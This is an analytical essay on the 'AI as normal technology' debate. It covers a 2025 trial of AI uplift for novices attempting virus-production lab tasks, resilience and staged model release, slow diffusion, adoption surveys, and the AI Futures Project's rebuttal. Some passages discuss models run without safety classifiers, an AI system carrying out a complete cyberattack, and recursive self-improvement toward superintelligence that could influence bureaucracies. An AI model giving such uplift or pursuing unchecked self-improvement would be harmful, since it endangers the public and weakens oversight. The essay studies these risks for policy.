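Researchers have now run the kind of comparison in biology that the 2024 paper found missing. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience for a randomized trial between June and August 2025. Over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave 77 participants AI models and the internet, and 76 the internet alone. Participants received no written procedures and had to work out which materials they needed. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests.

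Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also tended to get further through the procedures. When Hong and colleagues pooled the data after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. These results make a very large effect unlikely, but they are compatible with either no effect or a doubling. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

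Novices gain much more from AI on tasks that involve no physical work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate on computer-based biology tasks than novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests with an expert comparison. Together the studies support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that much of the difficulty is practical. They also show that comparisons with the same baseline can be alarming or reassuring, depending on the task.

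The laboratory result may not hold for later models. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, which frequently suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and later models may do this less. Their baseline was the internet, so they measured what AI in general adds, although the AI group had access to something close to an unrestricted open-weight model. A trial of novices also cannot show how much a trained biologist would gain. A trained biologist already has practical skills, and might be held back mainly by a lack of the kind of knowledge a model can provide.

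### Resilience, nonproliferation and buying time

The journalist Derek Thompson accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI would affect jobs slowly, but not their view of its dangers. He argued that AI's risks emerge in ways even its developers do not foresee, which could justify "extraordinary" rules against selling products that are too dangerous. In a 2026 reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that slow diffusion does not protect against misuse, because an attacker need not wait for organizations to adopt AI. They said the danger depends on the offense-defense balance and on *resilience*, society's capacity to withstand, adapt to and recover from harm.

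Narayanan and Kapoor prefer investing in resilience to *nonproliferation*, which means limiting who can build or obtain powerful models. They argue that nuclear nonproliferation has been very costly, but that governments could partly enforce it because nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium. AI has no comparable physical bottleneck, and they estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. To keep dangerous capabilities scarce for longer, governments would have to license models and restrict open weights. Even then, one discovery that made training cheaper could undo the policy.

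Resilience would help wherever an attack came from. Narayanan and Kapoor want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, and they want rewards for reporting flaws to cover more than technology companies' products. In biology they recommend better screening of synthetic biology orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials. They point out that fuzzers and similar tools have been "superhuman" at finding software flaws for years. These tools were free to everyone, and defenders used them routinely.

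That precedent is weaker than they suggest. A fuzzer finds a flaw, but someone with skill usually still has to turn it into a break-in, whereas Astra carried out the whole attack. And when defenses are spread across society, an attacker can look for the hospital or DNA supplier with the weakest ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that governments have not done the work resilience requires, which includes legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies. They call the US policy response so far underwhelming. Britain has a similar problem. The NCSC warns in its *Cyber chief* statement that "tech on the cheap" has left British organizations exposed, and it calls for urgent investment. If governments do not invest in resilience, Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to end up with more burdensome and less effective restrictions.

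Underinvestment in defense is also the best reason to restrict access for a while. Suppose defenders need 12 months to prepare for a new capability, and open-weight models will have it in five. Attackers would then have seven months before defenders are ready. A three-month delay in their access would shorten that period to four months, a cut of more than 40%. The delay helps more if defenders can use the model in the meantime to fix flaws before criminals start looking for them.

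Anthropic's restricted access to Mythos works partly this way, and an open-weight developer can do something similar. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI had vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 first, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

A delay helps only if defenders use the time. A school with no security staff may be no safer after three months, and is unlikely to be among the first to get access. Honest users also lose the model's benefits while they wait. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that restricting access might help in the short run, and that good testing before release could give defenders more time. They object to making restriction the main defense. They are probably right about cybersecurity, where attacks are frequent and defenders can learn from each one. Their case is weaker for engineered pandemics, because a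 single success could be catastrophic. A few extra months could help a great deal there if governments used them to make DNA suppliers screen their orders.

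## Why they expect AI's effects to spread slowly

The time governments have to build defenses depends partly on how quickly AI changes ordinary life. Narayanan and Kapoor expect its large economic effects to take decades, even if models keep improving fast. They accept that criminals could use AI sooner, so their claim is mainly about hospitals, law firms, factories and other organizations.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process by which AI comes to affect society into stages. *Invention* produces a new method, such as the language model, and *innovation* turns the method into a product. Adoption and diffusion follow. Narayanan gives an example from software in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference. The language model led to the AI code editor, which individuals now use to make simple apps. Extreme personalization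 of software might follow once society has adapted.

Speeding up one stage may barely shorten the whole process. Suppose a hypothetical hospital tool takes two years to invent, three to turn into a product and 15 to spread. If AI cut the first stage to a day, the process would take about 18 years instead of 20. This argument assumes that AI doesn't also speed up the later stages, which critics dispute.

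### What slows each stage

Products that can do serious harm need testing in the real world. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in more conditions and collect better data, which improved the software again. But the process took over two decades, because mistakes on a public road can kill people, so each round could be only somewhat more ambitious than the last.

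Much of what an organization knows is also unwritten. A dental receptionist may know which dentist runs late and which patients need longer appointments. An AI assistant has to learn this separately at each practice, and privacy rules may stop practices from pooling what their assistants learn.

Safety concerns slow adoption further where errors can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of "predictive optimization", the use of machine learning to predict people's behavior, such as which defendants will reoffend, and make decisions about them. Most of these tools used decades-old statistical methods, and none used the kind of network behind modern language models.

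They give the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, sold by the health-records company Epic. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. The tool had learned to predict sepsis partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for it. This made it look accurate on old records but didn't help doctors who hadn't yet noticed the illness.

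Redesigning organizations is usually the slowest stage. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Paul David's study of factory electrification, in which the productivity gains took nearly 40 years to appear after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they had rearranged their buildings around production lines and changed how they organized, hired and trained their workers.

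The comparison is imperfect, because a law firm can start using a new model overnight on computers it already owns. In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant deployment has probably made diffusion slightly faster. They may be understating the effect, given how much it cost to rebuild a factory. But the firm still has to decide who checks the model's work and how junior lawyers will learn the job, and instant deployment doesn't help with either.

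### Why a high score may not mean useful work

GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the score was weak evidence of whether it could practice law. Narayanan and Kapoor call this a problem of *construct validity*, meaning whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Benchmarks need answers that are easy to mark, so they can easily test whether a model sorts legal requests by subject, but not whether it plans a good legal strategy, since competent lawyers disagree about strategy. Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation of the hard-to-mark work to change the profession most.

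A single score also may not show how dependable a model is. In the July 2026 keynote, published in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan pointed out that 70% accuracy can mean an agent always succeeds on certain kinds of task, or that it has a 30% chance of failing on any task. Suppose an agent processes 1,000 invoices and gets 700 right. In the first case, a company can give it the kinds of invoice it handles correctly and leave the rest to staff. In the second, somebody has to check all 1,000.

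Narayanan's team measured this consistency, along with how well agents handle small changes, whether they detect their own failures, and whether people can undo the damage. The team tested models that three leading companies released over about 24 months. Accuracy rose dramatically over that period, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Low reliability probably matters less in programming, where automatic tests can catch many errors easily, than in a hospital.

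Even a reliable agent may speed up only part of a job. Narayanan divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering something the engineer can answer for. Writing code was only about a third of the work, he says. If AI makes that third ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job takes

2/3 + (1/3 × 1/10) = 0.7

of the time it used to, so an engineer produces about 1.4 times as much. With instant coding the limit would be 1.5 times. But if AI also halved the time for deciding and delivering, the engineer would produce about 2.7 times as much. So the forecast depends heavily on whether AI stays out of the other two thirds. Narayanan says it is not compressing them, and that they may even be growing.

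### How many people use AI, and for how much of their work

According to the 2025 essay, 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The technology can therefore look as if it is spreading very fast even though it takes up little of the working day. Brookings calls the spread of AI among firms and workers its extensive margin, and the degree to which it alters their work its intensive margin.

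These figures come from surveys reported in Bick, Blandin and Deming's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024). A later version of the paper shows the same gap. By late 2024, 45% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, but only 10% of workers used it every workday. The economists have continued the survey, and newer results appear in the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) and the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) gives the hours saved in each quarter.

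| Measure (US, ages 18 to 64) | 2024 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI | 45% | 62% |
| Workers who use it for their job | 33% | 45% |
| Workers who used it for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Work hours in which people used it | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Work hours it saved | 1.4% | 2.2% |

Every measure has risen, but the amount of work involved is still small. A saving of 2.2% over a 40-hour week is about 52 minutes per worker. If only people who used AI that week saved time, and they worked the same hours as everyone else, each saved a little over two hours. The new 6.3% is not comparable with the essay's upper figure of 3.5%, because the newer series was already at 4.1% in 2024.

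These savings are workers' own estimates, and the highest answer they could choose was "more than 4" hours. A programmer whose agents do a week's work overnight would therefore give the same answer as someone who saves five hours. If a few people are getting enormous help from agents, the survey will miss much of it.

The St. Louis Fed calls adoption "widespread but shallow". The share of workers who use AI is at least 20% in more than 80% of occupations, but it reaches 50% for fewer than 3% of job tasks. Medical secretaries use AI far less than researchers had predicted from the content of their jobs (16.8% against 61%). The St. Louis Fed says occupations built around sensitive records tend to lag, which fits the argument about safety and privacy. But people who have used AI for at least six months apply it to more of their tasks, so use may deepen as workers gain experience.

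Firms seem to be adopting AI more slowly than their own employees. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that about 18% of US firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, while about 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work. Part of the difference may come from counting a small shop and a giant employer as one firm each. Some of it probably comes from workers using AI without their employer having decided to adopt it.

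The effects on productivity and jobs are harder to see. Bick, Blandin and colleagues found in *Mind the Gap* (2026) that productivity had grown faster in industries that used more AI, in both Europe and the United States. They did not establish that AI was the cause, and they found no clear link between AI use and changes in employment. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay named translators among the few occupations with substantial job losses, but in the 2026 keynote Narayanan said translators' employment had remained more or less stable.

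### The AI Futures Project's reply

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, thinks AI is already spreading unusually fast. Its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users of AI, when the boldest ones would set the pace. Hospitals were slow to buy sepsis tools because each purchase took meetings, contracts and training, but doctors started using ChatGPT without any of these. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors used it for clinical decisions, and another in which adoption among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

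This is a good objection to the list of 50 predictive tools, which mostly covers an earlier kind of AI. The figures for doctors and lawyers are less persuasive, because they measure how many people use AI at all. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors in 2024 reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. The two surveys may not conflict, since "clinical decisions" can cover much more than diagnosis, but it is hard to tell from the 76% figure alone how far doctors rely on the answers.

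The AI Futures Project also argues that hours of use are the wrong measure. People spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and an official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one session. (Several news outlets reported that this might have happened in 2025, but the US government denied it.) The argument is right for decisions that affect millions of people, but it is less relevant to productivity across an economy, where one bold firm has little effect until others copy it.

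The AI Futures Project suggests that the simplest measure might be how much users will pay for AI, which it says is rising historically fast. Spending can reflect the use of agents that run unattended, which a survey of working hours captures poorly. But it doesn't show whether customers have reorganized their work or whether the AI was worth what they paid.

The group objects to the "speed limits" by pointing out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It argues that self-driving cars took two decades because AI needed far more data than a person does, and that future AI may need less, possibly even less than people do. This probably weakens the argument from unwritten knowledge, since an assistant that learned a dental practice's habits in a day would hardly be delayed by them. It weakens the argument from safety testing less, because a car that learned to drive in a week would still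 have to cover enough miles to show that it rarely killed anyone.

The most important disagreement is over whether AI could remove the bottlenecks itself. The AI Futures Project expects AI companies to benefit first, because they are skilled users and face little regulation. These companies would use AI to build better AI, and eventually superintelligence, which could then help remove other obstacles, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. The project also counts governments and militaries among the adopters that matter most, but the 2025 essay leaves out military AI.

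Narayanan argues in the keynote that the main obstacles lie outside the laboratory. Clinical trials often need thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years. AI could choose better drugs to test, help write the applications and help recruit patients, but even a very capable AI couldn't observe a drug's five-year effects in a month. Other delays come from rules, such as a ban on using AI for a certain task, and a persuasive enough AI or its owners might get those rules changed quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is therefore stronger for delays spent waiting for results than for delays caused by rules.

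### Self-improvement, from a side issue to a research program

Narayanan and Kapoor discussed recursive self-improvement only briefly in the 2025 essay, where they thought a gradual increase in automated AI research was more likely than a sudden break. They kept their position in the guide that September, but admitted in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved self-improvement.

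By July 2026 Narayanan was taking the possibility of AI self-improvement more seriously, though he said he was not very worried about it. He distinguished four ideas that people often conflate: self-improvement, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. In his view, none of them implies the others. A system that "built its successor" might only have tried many small variations and kept the ones that worked, or it might have replaced the creativity of the world's AI researchers. He thought near-term self-improvement could greatly increase easily measured qualities such as speed and efficiency.

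The November 2026 essay made measuring progress toward self-improvement the first item on STABL's research agenda. In it, Kapoor and colleagues reported that expert reviewers had rejected the papers AI agents produced in their first tests of open-ended research. The rejections are evidence that those agents could not replace researchers. They are weaker evidence on whether the agents speed research up, because an agent can save a laboratory months of coding and testing without writing a good paper.

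The "missing quadrant" in the essay's title is the position of people who take both AI's potential and the bottlenecks seriously. Kapoor and colleagues still say that human and organizational change will limit the pace more than capabilities will, and they still want resilience at the center of safety policy. But they have moved from pointing out bottlenecks to asking which ones society should remove, and whether, for instance, computer simulation could make drug testing faster. If STABL succeeds, AI will spread faster than the 2025 essay predicted, and readers will have to work out whether the forecast was wrong or AI spread faster because people followed good advice.

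In its reply to the 2025 essay, the AI Futures Project predicted that AI would enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, producing models capable enough to make the limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe irrelevant. In his keynote, Narayanan put economic transformation a couple of decades away. He thinks it depends on much more than capability, so the loop could begin on the AI Futures Project's schedule without proving him wrong.

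### What would count against the thesis

In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor reduce their thesis to a causal framework in which a long chain of steps lies between capability and impact, and people can intervene at many of them. They regard this as a very weak claim and say many readers find it "almost tautological". They also say that neither a disappointing model nor a new breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it, which raises the question of whether anything could refute it. Their position is consistent, because the thesis concerns what happens after a breakthrough. But a long chain of steps can happen quickly or slowly, so the framework alone does not predict that AI's effects will take decades to spread.

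The 2025 essay does make one prediction that people can score. AI, it says, will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, especially teams with simple automated tools. The reasoning is that such events contain a lot of chance, and that good human teams are already close to the limit. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, where lower is better. If an event has probability *q* given the available evidence and someone forecasts *p*, the expected score is

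*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The first term is chance, which better reasoning cannot remove. It is 0.21 when *q* is 0.7. The second term is the forecaster's own error, and Narayanan and Kapoor are in effect claiming that trained teams have made it very small. But *q* depends on the evidence. An AI that read every local newspaper in a country might find evidence that moves *q* from 0.7 to 0.9, which would lower the first term to 0.09. The guide accepts that better data lowers the limit, so the dispute is partly about how much useful evidence human teams leave unread.

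The AI Futures Project agrees that forecasting accuracy has a limit but sees no reason to place it at the human level. It argues that in 1980 anyone would have named professional pundits as the best possible forecasters, yet "superforecasters" and weighted crowds later did better. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that tools are part of human ability, so better AI can improve both sides of the comparison. This makes their prediction harder to disprove. A fair test would give the human team only simple tools, as Narayanan and Kapoor specified, and would settle in advance how large a gap counts as "meaningful". Their essay leaves open how much to allow for people's poor calibration, which is a large part of what the Brier score measures. Even a clear win for AI would mostly weaken their view of superintelligence, since organizations would still have to adopt a brilliant forecasting system.

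The survey of hours saved is a better test of the claim about pace. The share of hours saved rose from 1.4% to 2.2% in a year and a half. It will reach 10% around the end of 2041 if it keeps adding the same number of percentage points each year, or in 2031 if it keeps growing by the same proportion, about a third a year. The existing data fit either path, and the two would still differ little by the end of 2028, at 3.4% and 4.4%. If the share reached 10% by then, that would be hard to reconcile with a process that takes decades, particularly if hospitals and courts had changed as much as software companies.

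Narayanan's exception for a "discontinuity" also needs to be more precise. The AI Futures Project predicts continuous but extremely steep growth, which is not a discontinuity in the strict sense. If AI transformed most industries within five years without a sudden jump, a defender of Narayanan and Kapoor's view could say either that the exception had never applied or that the five years of growth were the discontinuity. Narayanan and Kapoor could prevent that argument by saying now what pace of change would be too fast to fit their view.
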